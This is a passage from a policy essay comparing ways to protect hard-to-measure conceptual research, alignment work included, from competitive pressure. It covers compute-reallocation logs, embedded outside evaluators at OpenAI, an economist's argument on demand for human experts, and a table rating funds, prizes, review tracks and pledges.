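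A stricter scheme would have helped with OpenAI's promise. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the type of work, the user, the model and the hours, and publish the totals. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips away from making models more capable. In the paper's example, that work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that companies could cheat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to catch the shift in their example, and probably a company that promised 20% and delivered 2%. It would not protect conceptual researchers, whose work hardly appears in the logs.

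Outside inspectors could ask about people as well as chips. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match this access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped organise the earlier alignment prize, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

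One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but can't object merely because a finding is unfavourable. This strengthens enforcement on the questions the assessors have agreed to study, which concern how models behave and the safeguards around them. None of those questions is about how many people work on problems without a benchmark.

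### Will buyers pay for people who understand?

The economist Filipe Campante expects AI to increase demand for human experts. In an October 2026 essay on Henry Farrell's blog, prompted by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he argues that knowledge is of little use to people who can't understand it. AI is very good at producing work that looks expert but that outsiders can't assess, and when reliable judgement becomes scarce, the people who can supply it become more valuable.

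Campante supports this with an experiment he ran with Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen on readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. One group tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. A control group saw only real photographs and guessed where they came from, with no mention of AI. The first group struggled with the task and reported less trust in news from many sources, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet they visited its site more often afterwards and were more likely to remain subscribers. Campante's essay does not give the size of these effects.

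Trust in a newspaper can fall while demand for it rises. Suppose a reader used to judge 90% of pictures correctly alone and 95% with the newspaper's help. After AI improves, she judges 60% correctly alone and 80% with help. The newspaper is less reliable than before, but its help now raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

Something similar has begun to happen in mathematics, where OpenAI needed outside experts to explain what its results meant. But the members of the advisory group it helped set up are unpaid, which suggests that a need for trusted interpreters doesn't automatically create paid jobs for them.

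A newspaper subscriber gets the benefit of her own subscription, and the newspaper can shut out people who don't pay. Research funders can't exclude others this way. Once a mathematician publishes a clear account of a machine's proof, every university can read it, including those that contributed nothing. Institutions deciding whether to pay for explanations therefore face the five-institution game again, even if they all value the explanations highly.

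A funder is also less likely than a reader to discover its mistakes. A reader who shares a fake picture may be embarrassed the same day, while a programme officer who neglects a good concept may never find out. Readers also already knew the *Süddeutsche* from its decades of reporting. A funder choosing among unknown researchers with unfamiliar ideas has no such record to go on, and if it falls back on famous names, it will repeat the bias that Huber's experiment found among referees.

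Universities and funders have long preferred quick results. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that projects expected to bring quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. He also notes that only about 19% of applications to Britain's main public research funder succeed, so researchers have to keep producing papers to support the next application. Most scientists disliked the preference for quick results but kept working under it, as the game predicts when each of them needs the next grant.

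Campante considers the objection that people may not need to understand something if they can see that it works. He replies that experts will then be needed to test it. Such tests are often the work that AI is making cheap, so his reply protects laboratory scientists better than people who invent concepts. Experts who interpret results also need a finished result to explain. A mathematician could earn a living explaining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an alignment researcher who suspects that everyone is asking the wrong question has no such result.

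The argument is strongest where a buyer would lose money by misunderstanding an AI system. A hospital that might be sued over a diagnostic AI has good reason to pay someone who understands when it fails, and so does an insurer. These buyers could fund a good deal of work that depends on judgement about AI systems already in use, but they would have little reason to fund work on systems that don't exist yet.

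### The protections compared

The table shows how each proposal does on the four tests. It lists mathematicians' pledges separately from company promises because mathematicians personally bear the burden of keeping their pledges.

| Protection | Who pays? | Does a rival gain by defecting? | Who can enforce it? | Can people relabel other work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company, from money it competes with | Yes, immediately | Nobody outside, without access to its records | Easily, since "safety" covers so much |
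| Public reserve | Taxpayers | Little within one country, though other countries benefit free | Legislators and auditors, until ministers change the terms | Yes, and this is its main weakness |
| Endowed fund | A donor, in advance | No, because the money has no other permitted use | Trustees and the courts, under its charter | Less easily under a narrow charter |
| Long grants to people | A funder that can wait | Somewhat, if rivals show results sooner | The funder, at each review | No project to relabel, but winners can switch to checkable work |
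| Expert-judged prize | A donor, plus entrants' unpaid time | Little, but the donor can simply stop | The organiser, for one round at a time | Judges read finished work, but AI makes entries cheap |
| Separate review track | Volunteer reviewers | Little between conferences, but reviewers gain by shirking | The chairs, who control the places | Yes, with technical papers and AI-written opinion |
| Grading significance in journals | Referees and the journal | Yes, as eLife's lost impact factor shows | Editors, within their own journal | Only if referees fail to notice |
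| Disclosure of AI use | Authors | Yes, for authors who conceal it | Editors, but they can rarely check | Authors can understate what AI did |
| AI as assistant | The organiser, at a dollar or so a paper | Yes, because a scorer saves more of reviewers' time | Organisers, by controlling who sees the comments | No protected category exists to imitate |
| Mathematicians' pledges | Each signatory | Yes, in competition for jobs | Only the signatories' consciences | AI use is easy to hide |

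Disclosure and mathematicians' pledges both rely on voluntary declarations, which nobody can police. Jimenez and colleagues identify the same weakness in publishing rules. They suggest replacing such declarations with a machine-readable record of how AI contributed, along with code that lets others rerun the work. This would suit a paper built on data, but an essay has no code to rerun, and its author could leave a conversation with an AI system out of the record.

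Endowed funds hold up best under competition, mainly because the donor has paid before any competition begins. But they are rare, and one large enough to support a whole field would need a donor who cares about work whose value nobody can demonstrate. Public reserves can be much larger. The earlier example, in which disguised applications eliminated a reserve's benefit, suggests that relabelling harms them more than defection does. A country that loses some of the benefit to free riders still gets the research it paid for, which it would not if disguised benchmark projects filled its reserve.

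Money also makes relabelling worse. Few people would disguise a paper to get into a small workshop, but many would do it for a five-year salary, so a reserve needs stricter judges as it grows. This may partly explain why inexpensive venues such as Onward! and CIDR have lasted more than twenty years. They offer a place for conceptual papers and some prestige, but no grants to write them, and a rival conference would gain almost nothing if they closed.

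The tests measure whether a protection will last, not whether it does any good. An endowment can fund a group of friends who praise one another's essays for fifty years without competition forcing it to stop. Funders of the most durable protections therefore most need outside judges and the blind comparisons between winners and near misses described earlier, since competition will not expose their mistakes.
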